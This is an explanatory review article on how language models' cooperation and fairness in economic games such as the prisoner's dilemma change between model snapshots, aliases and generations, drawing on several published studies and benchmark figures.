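# How the strategic behavior of language models changes from one version to the next

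## Versions, games and what counts as drift

Large language models can play the simple games that economists use to study cooperation, fairness and trust. A researcher describes the rules in plain text, asks the model for a move and records its choices over many rounds. Models differ widely in their choices, even within the same company. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of its decisions, while GPT-5 Nano, a small model that OpenAI released about a year later, cooperated in 1.5%.

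The gap may exist because OpenAI changed its training in a way that made its models less cooperative, on purpose or as a side effect. GPT-5 Nano is also a smaller and cheaper product than GPT-4o Mini, so size, and not only release date, may explain part of the gap. Or the figures may describe only these two models, in which case the next release could be more cooperative or less. The explanation matters to companies that let a model negotiate or buy for them and then upgrade it, and to readers who want to know whether a published result about how "GPT" plays still holds.

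A model's strategic disposition is how it tends to choose when its payoff depends on what others do. The most common measure of it is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model takes the cooperative option. Drift is a change in such a measure between versions on the same test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines a disposition as a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, but strategic tendencies may not be stable.

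### How developers build and serve a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, typically by collecting ratings of its answers from people or other AI models and adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Affonso suspects that post-training accounts for most of the differences in cooperation, because models from different companies play competitive games similarly but differ greatly in how they play cooperative ones. The inference is reasonable, but comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training caused the differences.

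A snapshot is a fixed, dated set of weights. Its name often includes the date, as in gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Customers can usually also request plain gpt-4o, which is an alias, a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, includes the use of a bare alias because a program may start to behave differently even though nobody has changed its code.

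The model behind an alias can change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their models and found that the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Since its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots. Google's gemini-3.7-flash looks like the name of one definite version, but from 8 October 2026 Google routed requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*).

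A generation is a numbered release in a model family, such as Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3. A tier is a size and price class within one generation, such as OpenAI's Mini and Nano or Anthropic's Haiku and Opus. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can set the amount of reasoning on many of them.

The answers a user sees depend on more than the model's weights. Most chat products place a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of whatever the user types, and the provider may also filter answers or route a request to one of several models. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for any undisclosed change that materially alters what users see, whether or not the weights have changed. Researchers usually avoid some of these layers by using the provider's programming interface (API) with no system prompt of their own, as Affonso did, but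 they still cannot see everything the provider adds.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model's next piece of text is chosen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible piece. At temperature 0 the system nearly always picks the most likely one, while at 1.0, the setting Affonso used, it picks each piece with its assigned probability, so the same question can get different answers. A low temperature makes one snapshot's answers more repeatable but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, doesn't guarantee that the provider will still be serving that snapshot next month.

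Old versions also disappear. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and went back to them a year later. The providers had retired two, a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used, and only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name. Providers' notice of such changes ranged from none to six months. Researchers who want to compare an old model with a new one on the same test therefore often have to rely on old results.

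### The games

Researchers have used the prisoner's dilemma more than any other game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Affonso's standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. Two players who reason this way earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

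Any payoffs in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma, but their sizes still matter. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues gave each player 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating, both in this version and in Affonso's. But a player who cooperates against a defector gets 5 points less than by defecting here, compared with 1 point less in Affonso's version. People respond to such differences. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies and found that an index of the risk of being the only cooperator best explained how cooperation varied across games played once. Cooperation rates from two studies with different payoffs are therefore weak evidence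 of drift, even if the studies tested successive versions of one model.

Akata and colleagues also set the pattern for presenting a game to a model. They turned the payoffs into sentences, labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same player, and gave it a record of all earlier moves before each round. Affonso followed the same pattern but also shuffled the letters and their order, so that a model's bias toward one letter would not be mistaken for cooperation.

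Repetition changes the game because a player can answer a defection in a later round. If nobody knows when the game will end, even selfish players can do better by cooperating. If everyone knows that it ends after round ten, an argument called backward induction leads to defection in every round. No round follows the tenth, so defecting is the better choice there, just as in a single game. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine cannot win cooperation in round ten, and defecting is better in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about the opponent, while the earlier steps depend on expecting the opponent to reason the same way.

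In their own ten-round games, GPT-4o cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 cooperated in the first nine and defected in the tenth. The cooperation rates, 100% and 90%, look close, but they don't show that GPT-5 defected only in the last round, when a player who knows the game is ending has more reason to defect.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In one of Affonso's versions, four players each hold 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays half a token to every player, so contributing one produces two tokens for the group but returns only half a token to the giver. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20. A player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything ends with 25. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 10.

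Three further games measure generosity and trust between two people:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, here 100 tokens, and the other has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the division, and then both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept a single token, so a selfish proposer would offer no more. Because a low offer risks rejection, a generous offer may reflect caution as much as fairness, and the dictator game removes that motive.
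- In the trust game, a sender passes on some of 10 tokens, the experimenter triples the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. Selfish receivers would return nothing, so selfish senders would send nothing.

The human benchmarks come from large bodies of earlier experiments. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 37 papers on the ultimatum game. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. Mengel's studies had more than 3,500 participants. The ultimatum figures here come from Oosterbeek and colleagues, and the others are the averages and typical ranges that Affonso gives.

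| Game | Prediction for purely selfish players | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Defect | About 37% cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, known number of rounds | Defect in every round | 10 to 20% cooperate in the last round |
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | Contribute 37.7% of their tokens |
| Dictator | Keep everything | Give away 20 to 30% |
| Ultimatum | Offer the minimum; accept any offer | Offer 40%; reject 16% of offers |
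| Trust | Send nothing; return nothing | Send about 50%; return about 37% of the tripled amount |

The trust figures imply that a typical sender barely breaks even, since 5 tokens become 15 and about 5.5 come back. All of these averages vary with the set-up. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer a smaller share when the sum is larger, and Johnson and Mislin found that the amount people send depends on whether their partner is simulated. The benchmarks help a reader judge whether a model's rate is high or low by human standards, but not how a model ought to play. Drift can also be large without crossing any of them.

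### Four comparisons that go by the name of drift

Any two measurements of a model differ somewhat, even if the model has not changed. Suppose a model cooperates half the time and a researcher records 100 independent decisions on each of two days. The two rates will often differ by 7 percentage points by chance alone, and about one time in twenty they will differ by 14 or more. Rounds within one game are not independent, since each move responds to the last, so the noise is usually larger. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which measures the same snapshot twice to see how much the results differ. Only a clearly larger difference between versions counts as possible drift.

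Researchers make four different comparisons. The first is between the same alias on two dates, which lets the tester keep more of the other conditions fixed than the other three do. Between those dates the provider may have changed nothing, changed only a filter, or put a new snapshot behind the name, and the tester usually cannot tell which. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, gives an example from outside games. In August 2025 the developers of an existing benchmark had found that GPT-5, reached through OpenAI's API, produced about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October the same test on the same model name gave roughly the reverse. Results for GPT-4o were about the same on both dates, which makes a change in the testing procedure a less likely explanation.

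Comparing two snapshots of one model removes doubt about whether the weights changed. Kaplan cites the best-known example, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The product and its market position stay the same, so a difference beyond noise points to whatever the developer did to the model between snapshots, which developers seldom disclose.

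Two generations of the same tier may differ in almost everything inside the model, including the pretraining data, the design, the post-training and the amount of reasoning. Test settings are also hard to keep the same. When Facchini ran one task on several companies' 2026 models, Anthropic's did not accept a temperature setting and Google's did not let the tester switch off its reasoning. Comparing generations is still a practical way to find out what a customer gets from an upgrade, but it gives little evidence of what caused the difference.

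The widest comparison is between models that differ in both generation and tier, as GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano do in the opening contrast. Tier matters even within a generation. Affonso measured 38.5% cooperation for GPT-4.1 Mini and 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. The closer match for GPT-4o Mini is GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated in 6.3% of decisions. That is still a fall of 44 percentage points, so most of the gap remains, although the decline is now eightfold rather than 33-fold.

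### Trait of a developer or trait of a snapshot

The way a model plays may come from something lasting in how its developer trains models, such as the conduct that its raters reward or the written principles that it trains toward. It may instead be a by-product of one training run that the next run will not reproduce.

What to expect from the next release depends on whether cooperation is a trait of the developer's training or of the individual snapshot. Suppose one company's last three models in a tier cooperated about 70% of the time and another's about 10%. If cooperation is a trait of the developer's training, each company's next model should land near its predecessor, and the gap between the companies should persist. The pattern should also appear in other tiers and in other games that call for cooperation. If cooperation is a trait of the snapshot, the predecessor's rate should predict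 the next model's rate no better than the average of all current models does, and two models from one company should differ about as much as two models from different companies.

A trait's persistence across versions would not by itself establish the developer hypothesis, because nearly all models can share a trait. Facchini had models from five companies act as a venture investor, keeping the startup pitch the same and changing only the founder's name, gender and university. In all sixteen runs, spread over thirteen months, the models gave more money to graduates of elite universities. That tendency outlived several models, but it cannot be attributed to any one company. Its size also varied a good deal from model to model. Similarly, a company's models could always lean toward cooperation, but by amounts that could not be predicted from earlier versions.

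The developer hypothesis is also hard to disprove. If the cooperation rate of a company's models collapses, a defender can say that the company changed its training, and outsiders can rarely check. A company that rewrote its post-training for every release would produce the same scatter that the snapshot hypothesis predicts, even if post-training fully determined how each model plays. The developer hypothesis is therefore useful to outsiders only if it predicts an observable disposition that sets one developer's models apart from the rest and persists in the next version.

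## Dated snapshots and unannounced updates

A disposition that comes from a developer's training should survive at least a small update, from one snapshot of a product to the next. Researchers have compared successive snapshots in economic games only a few times, using models from 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI has since replaced those models several times, so their cooperation rates are out of date, but they still show how much play could change between snapshots of a product with the same name.

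### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

The most detailed comparison, *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), tested the 0301, 0613 and 1106 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023.

Phelps and Russell created 450 simulated participants in five equal groups: cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and neutral. Each participant started from a short role description, with three descriptions per group. One competitive role was a ruthless equities trader, and one altruistic role was a selfless philanthropist. The neutral roles were a participant in a psychology experiment, a helpful assistant and a blank description. For each description, they drew 30 random combinations of superficial features, such as capital letters, the labels of the two options, their order and whether the model had to explain its choice. This made it less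 likely that a reaction to one wording would be mistaken for a disposition.

Each participant played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against a programmed partner. Each player got $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. A lone defector got $7 and a lone cooperator got nothing. Of the four types of partner, one always cooperated and one always defected. The other two played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move, with one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. Every participant played every type of partner three times at each of two temperatures, 0.1 and 0.6, on each of the three snapshots. This made 72 games for each of the 450 participants, or 32,400 in total. The participants also played a dictator game in which they could give away between $0 and $4.

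In about one prisoner's dilemma game in ten, the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer, which left 29,146 games to analyze. About 4% of games were excluded in the cooperative group and 15% in the neutral group. If the snapshots also refused at different rates, some of the differences between them could reflect which games were excluded.

The results contradicted Phelps and Russell's prediction that all three snapshots would cooperate at the same rates in every condition. The odds of cooperating are the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. Compared with the June snapshot, these odds were 2.15 times as high in March and 1.41 times as high in November.

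These two ratios apply only to the baseline condition. Phelps and Russell describe that baseline as neutral participants facing a tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection, but their coefficients match their pairwise comparisons only if it is selfish participants facing a partner that always cooperates. For that pairing, the fitted model implies cooperation in roughly 54% of rounds in March, 35% in June and 43% in November, so even this one condition shows no steady trend.

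The table shows how many times higher the odds of cooperating were with a partner that always cooperated than with one that always defected. A value of 1 would mean that the partner's behavior made no difference. An asterisk marks a difference that did not meet Phelps and Russell's strict significance threshold (p < 0.0001).

| Role group | March (0301) | June (0613) | November (1106) |
|---|---|---|---|
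| Cooperative | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Neutral | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7* |
| Selfish | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5* |
| Competitive | 0.9* | 1.1* | 1.5* |

In all three versions, participants in the cooperative group cooperated much more with partners that cooperated, and the neutral participants did much the same. Cooperative participants in all three versions also treated a tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection about the same as one that always defected, although a single cooperative move would have led the tit-for-tat partner to cooperate.

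The altruistic group changed most. Phelps and Russell had expected altruists to cooperate whatever their partner did, and only the November snapshot came close. In the fitted model, altruistic participants cooperate with a constant defector about 52% of the time in March, 49% in June and 82% in November. With a constant cooperator, the rates are about 70%, 83% and 89%. A researcher who tested only the June version would have concluded that GPT-3.5 plays an altruist as a conditional cooperator, but the same test on the November version would have supported nearly the opposite conclusion.

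Phelps and Russell attribute the differences mainly to how much training on human feedback each snapshot received, and they interpret the November result as a better grasp of what altruism means. The selfish group partly fits that interpretation, since its cooperation also depended less on the partner in November, as expected of a player following a fixed role.

The dictator game fits a single shift toward altruism less well. Added together, the published coefficients imply that the odds of a larger gift from an altruistic participant were about 0.55 times as high in November as in June. The same role therefore became less generous in this game despite becoming more forgiving in the other, whereas a single shift should have raised both measures. The combined figure is a point estimate without its own significance test, and the ranking of the groups by generosity stayed broadly the same.

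The design also limits what the results show about GPT-3.5 itself. The instructions told the model to make decisions consistent with its role, so the study mostly measured how each snapshot played its assigned role. The neutral group came closest to default play, and its estimated cooperation fell by only six or seven percentage points between March and June, both with constant cooperators and with constant defectors. The altruistic group's cooperation with constant defectors rose by more than 30 points between June and November. Instructions can evidently bring out differences between versions that hardly show without them, which matters to a company that gives its negotiating agent a role and then changes the snapshot.

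### Narrower answers in later checkpoints

An average can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, looked at whole distributions of choices. They collected 50 valid answers per game from each of 17 models, using the five games described earlier and a risk game. In the risk game, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box adds to the winnings, but one contains a bomb that wipes them out. Opening 50 gives the highest expected payoff, and opening fewer is more cautious.

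Two of the comparisons are between snapshots (also called checkpoints) sold under the same model name. One compares GPT-4 from June 2023 with gpt-4-0125-preview from January 2024, and the other compares the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 pair is less closely matched, because OpenAI sold the January version as a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model.

GPT-4's answers became less varied in every game except the risk game, where it became more cautious. As the responder in the ultimatum game, the later version was closer to the rational strategy of accepting any offer. GPT-3.5's most common answers mostly stayed the same, but its answers became less varied when it played the ultimatum responder, the receiver in the trust game and the player in the risk game.

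This narrowing made both models' answers less like people's. Xie and colleagues compared the answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of answers would have to shift to match another. The distance from the human answers grew from 20.38 to 25.47 for GPT-4 and from 17.24 to 19.02 for GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the most human-like model they tested, probably because its answers varied so much. For a researcher simulating a population of human players, GPT-3.5 would have been a worse substitute after the update, even in games where its typical answer had not changed.

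The same distances allow a small test of whether a company's models resemble each other more than they resemble a competitor's.

| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 and January 2024 | 7.84 |
| GPT-4, June 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 7.77 |
| GPT-4, January 2024, and Claude 3 Opus | 6.50 |
| GPT-4, January 2024, and GPT-4o | 4.64 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 and January 2024 | 11.44 |
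| GPT-3.5, January 2024, and Claude 3 Haiku | 9.90 |

Both versions of GPT-4 played more like Claude 3 Opus than like each other, although the margin for the June version is negligible. The January version of GPT-3.5 played more like five models from three other companies than like its predecessor. One would expect these results if play depended on the snapshot rather than the developer. But the January GPT-4 was closest to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a few months later, and the June GPT-3.5 was closest to its successor. In these figures, models from the same developer sometimes play alike, but the resemblance is too weak to identify the developer.

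Sampling noise makes the small gaps in the table hard to interpret. With 50 answers per game, two runs of the same snapshot would also differ somewhat, and Xie and colleagues do not report how much. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the 11.44 distance for GPT-3.5, since some pairs of entirely different models are less than 5 apart, but it could easily explain the difference between 7.84 and 7.77.

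The two models also did not change in the same direction on every measure. Xie and colleagues scored how inconsistently each model weighed its own payoff against its partner's from game to game. Between the two checkpoints, GPT-4's score rose from 0.096 to 0.124, while GPT-3.5's fell slightly, from 0.168 to 0.160. This measure gives no evidence that OpenAI was training both models toward one view of how to treat a partner during those months.

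### March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same eight tasks, which ranged from mathematics to opinion surveys but included no games. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites the study as evidence that many updates happen silently. Chen and colleagues did argue that OpenAI's updates were opaque, but they compared dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. Their results show how much two snapshots can differ, but are only indirect evidence of what happens to an alias.

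Their opinion survey, which used 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, comes closest to a strategic choice because it has no correct answers. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions in both months but changed 27% of its answers. Randomness accounts for only a small part of that change. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, when it often explained that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

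In game experiments, researchers usually drop refusals and calculate the cooperation rate from the remaining answers. If a new snapshot refuses mainly when a prompt describes exploiting a partner, the cooperation rate rises even though the model plays the games it accepts as it did before. Researchers could easily mistake this rise for a change in strategy.

The study also shows how a change in the form of a model's answers can look like a change in what it can do. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, which alone yields an accuracy of about 50%. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

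In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing dropped from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March, so the code itself had improved.

Tests that use games can go wrong in the same ways. A model that stops reasoning before it answers may fall back on one option, which will raise the measured rate of either cooperation or defection. A program that looks for a single letter may misread or reject a move that arrives with extra formatting. Shuffling the labels, as Affonso did and as Phelps and Russell did, guards against the first problem when the model falls back on a particular letter, but researchers can detect the second only by reading the raw answers.

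Individual answers also changed more than the averages did. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of those differences would have appeared in a second run of the same version. But the example suggests that two snapshots with the same cooperation rate may cooperate in different situations, as the altruistic participants in the GPT-3.5 games did.

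### GPT-5 between August and October 2025

A more recent case does involve an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, reported the reversal mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5's replies to users with delusional ideas went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful within two months. How much this shows about silent updates depends on whether the two runs tested the same thing in the same way.

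The two runs used mostly the same setup. The August results came from Spiral-Bench, an existing benchmark by Samuel Paech, who also co-wrote the later study. Kirgis and colleagues kept only the August results for the 14 opening prompts that they also used. In both runs, another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, and GPT-5 graded the replies from both dates for this comparison.

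The October run used gpt-5-chat-latest through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. According to OpenAI's documentation, that name "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so it is an alias by design. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes the August model as the same API endpoint but gives the exact name only for October.

The name matters because OpenAI offered more than one GPT-5. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reproduces a chart from the benchmark that gives GPT-5 the best safety score, 87 points. That is hard to reconcile with the August figure, in which GPT-5 produced ten times as much harmful conduct as helpful conduct. Both results could be true if the chart showed the GPT-5 that OpenAI sold mainly to developers and the August figure came from the chat version. In that case both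 runs did use the same alias, but this is an inference.

OpenAI's documents suggest that the most likely explanation is a real change in the model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress, and compares the earlier version (gpt-5-aug-15) with the updated one (gpt-5-oct-3). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI had trained the model to recognize distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people toward professional care. Kirgis and colleagues counted de-escalation and referral to outside help as positive behaviors, so OpenAI had trained the model for much of the behavior they scored positively. They date their run only to early October, so there is a small chance that some conversations took place before the update.

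The steady results for GPT-4o fit this explanation, since the update applied to the default model. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. When GPT-5 graded the October conversations, helpful conduct outweighed harmful conduct by about ten to one. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, rated the average intensity per turn at 5.05 for helpful conduct and 1.95 for harmful conduct, a ratio of about 2.6.

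The change was also less secret than the study suggests. OpenAI published both documents on October 27, more than three weeks after the update. A researcher who had used the alias in the meantime could then have learned about the update from the documents, though not from the model's name.

This case supports both the view that conduct belongs to the developer and the view that it belongs to the snapshot. OpenAI chose a kind of conduct, trained for it and apparently got it, which is good evidence that post-training controls such behavior. But that control also made the model's behavior in August a poor guide to its behavior in October. If a developer can reverse a model's response to distress in seven weeks, it can probably reverse the way a model bargains too, so a stable disposition depends on the developer continuing to want it.

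An update aimed at one behavior may also change others. OpenAI's comparison of the August and October versions also covers prohibited content, tested with deliberately difficult prompts. The score for handling sexually exploitative requests rose from 0.785 to 0.910 and the score for harassment and threats rose from 0.653 to 0.706, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI may have targeted some of these categories. The scores and the two announcements don't show whether the model also became more generous or more trusting in a game.

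### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. New post-training is one way, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several others. The provider may change the system prompt, quantize the model (store its weights less precisely to save memory and computing time), or substitute a distilled model, usually a smaller one trained to imitate the original. A developer training a model toward some view of cooperation has no reason to intend the effects of quantization, but a customer who repeats a game would see only that the model's choices had changed, not what caused the change.

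*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how common such changes are. The researchers repeatedly requested a single token from each model and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the candidates. These probabilities shift when the weights or the software change, often long before a reader would notice a difference in the answers. Monitoring one model hourly costs about 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 API endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

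All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, but the company that hosts a model decides how to run it. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Researchers can rely on open weights for a replication only if they run the original weights themselves or know exactly what the host is running. The method detects that something has changed, but a small shift in probabilities may not affect a model's choices in a game.

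Even a dated name may not guarantee a fixed model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied agents that adapt to the verdicts of an AI evaluator and measured how strongly the agents and evaluator were coupled. With gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator, the average coupling score was 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight more runs with the same protocol and model name all scored exactly zero. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation.

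The difference between the months is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The exact zeros might have appeared because the evaluator had begun to give the same verdict every time, or because its answers had changed to a format that the scoring program could not read. Formatting marks around GPT-4's code caused a similar scoring failure in 2023. Either way, something probably changed on the provider's side, since the protocol had not, but it was not necessarily the weights. One such case is a reason to check dated snapshots from time to time, but it is not enough to conclude that providers often alter them.

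OpenAI now documents some updates more openly than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* compares its safety scores with those of a version labelled "GPT-5.5-Instant June Update", so customers can at least see when the model changed. The company also warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test questions change. Readers therefore cannot track a model's behavior by comparing figures across reports. The figures also cover only prohibited content, not bargaining or trust.

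No published study appears to have tested one alias on the same economic games on two dates. A researcher could do this inexpensively by running an alias and a dated snapshot of the same model side by side, then repeating both runs a few months later. The dated snapshot would serve as the control, as GPT-4o did in the GPT-5 case. Until someone does this, comparisons between snapshots are the best available guide, because when a provider moves an alias from one snapshot to the next, users get whatever differences exist between the two. If an alias had moved from the June to the November version of GPT-3.5, a company using it to play an altruistic partner would have seen cooperation with persistent defectors rise from about half of all rounds to four fifths, without changing its own software.

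## Successive generations tested on the same games

A new generation usually changes more of a model than a new snapshot does, so its play should change more too. The first studies of successive generations compared two of them in a few games and found large differences. Some of these had more to do with how well a model understood the game than with how willing it was to cooperate.

### GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Llama 2 to Llama 3

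Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in four games that all use payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2 points. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2. Swapping the 10 and the 5 gives the stag hunt, where the best move is to match the other player. Swapping the 3 and the 2 gives snowdrift, where the best move is to do the opposite of the other player. Making both swaps gives the harmony game, where cooperating scores more whatever the other player does.

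Lorè and Heydari placed each game in five settings, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a conversation between friends. Each game lasted one round, and they ran every combination 300 times.

GPT-3.5 mostly defected in all four games, even in the harmony game, where defecting only loses points. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one such choice, it wrote that 2 points were more than 3. The setting affected its choices more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 always cooperated in the harmony game and usually in the stag hunt, but it mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is mainly a gain in competence. If a model misreads the payoffs, its defection rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner when it read them correctly.

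The exception was the conversation between friends, in which GPT-4 cooperated in every game. But that prompt gave the model the goal of picking what would most benefit the friendship, so it may only have been following instructions. The prompts also labelled the options C and D, the usual abbreviations for cooperate and defect, which may have led the model to give textbook answers.

Meta's Llama 3 cooperated less than Llama 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had both models and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and readily forgave opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. Because these opponents never retaliated, defecting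 earned more in every round. Llama 3 may therefore have been less generous than Llama 2, or better at noticing that cooperation gained it nothing.

The two studies' results also differ for GPT-3.5. It mostly defected in the single-round games, which had a story attached, but was more cooperative than people in the long repeated games. The studies may also have used different snapshots of the model.

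### Twenty-five models, 38 games

Affonso addressed several of these problems by giving 25 models from seven developers the same 38 games. As described earlier, all the models played with neutral option labels, no system prompt and a temperature of 1.0. They made 826,990 decisions across 51,906 trials, each a complete game of five to twenty rounds.

The games fall into eight groups, such as coordination, trust, negotiation and competition. The cooperation rate is an average over a group of ten:

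- four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs
- three public goods games, in which each token in the pot pays every player 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 tokens
- a commons game, in which a shared resource collapses if the players take too much
- a restaurant game, in which diners split the bill equally and so have a reason to order the expensive dish
- the El Farol bar game, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go

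One of the paper's figures labels the result a prisoner's dilemma rate, but it is an average over ten kinds of repeated game. One of these, the El Farol game, has no cooperative option in the usual sense, and the paper gives no rule for deciding whether a player who contributes 4 tokens out of 10 has cooperated. Affonso compares the rates with the 37% of people who cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but that figure measures something different. The rates are more useful for comparing models with each other.

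Affonso had 16 mostly small and cheap models play each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. In a second design, nine larger models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much to run, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

### Cooperation rates by tier

The paper describes a steady decline across OpenAI's models, from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano, and a steady rise across Google's. The OpenAI series switches between tiers and leaves out three larger models. The table instead groups the published rates by tier, and each row uses results from only one design.

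| Developer and tier | Cooperation rate, earlier to later | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | Fixed strategies |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
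| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% | Fixed strategies |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% | Fixed strategies |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% | Fixed strategies |

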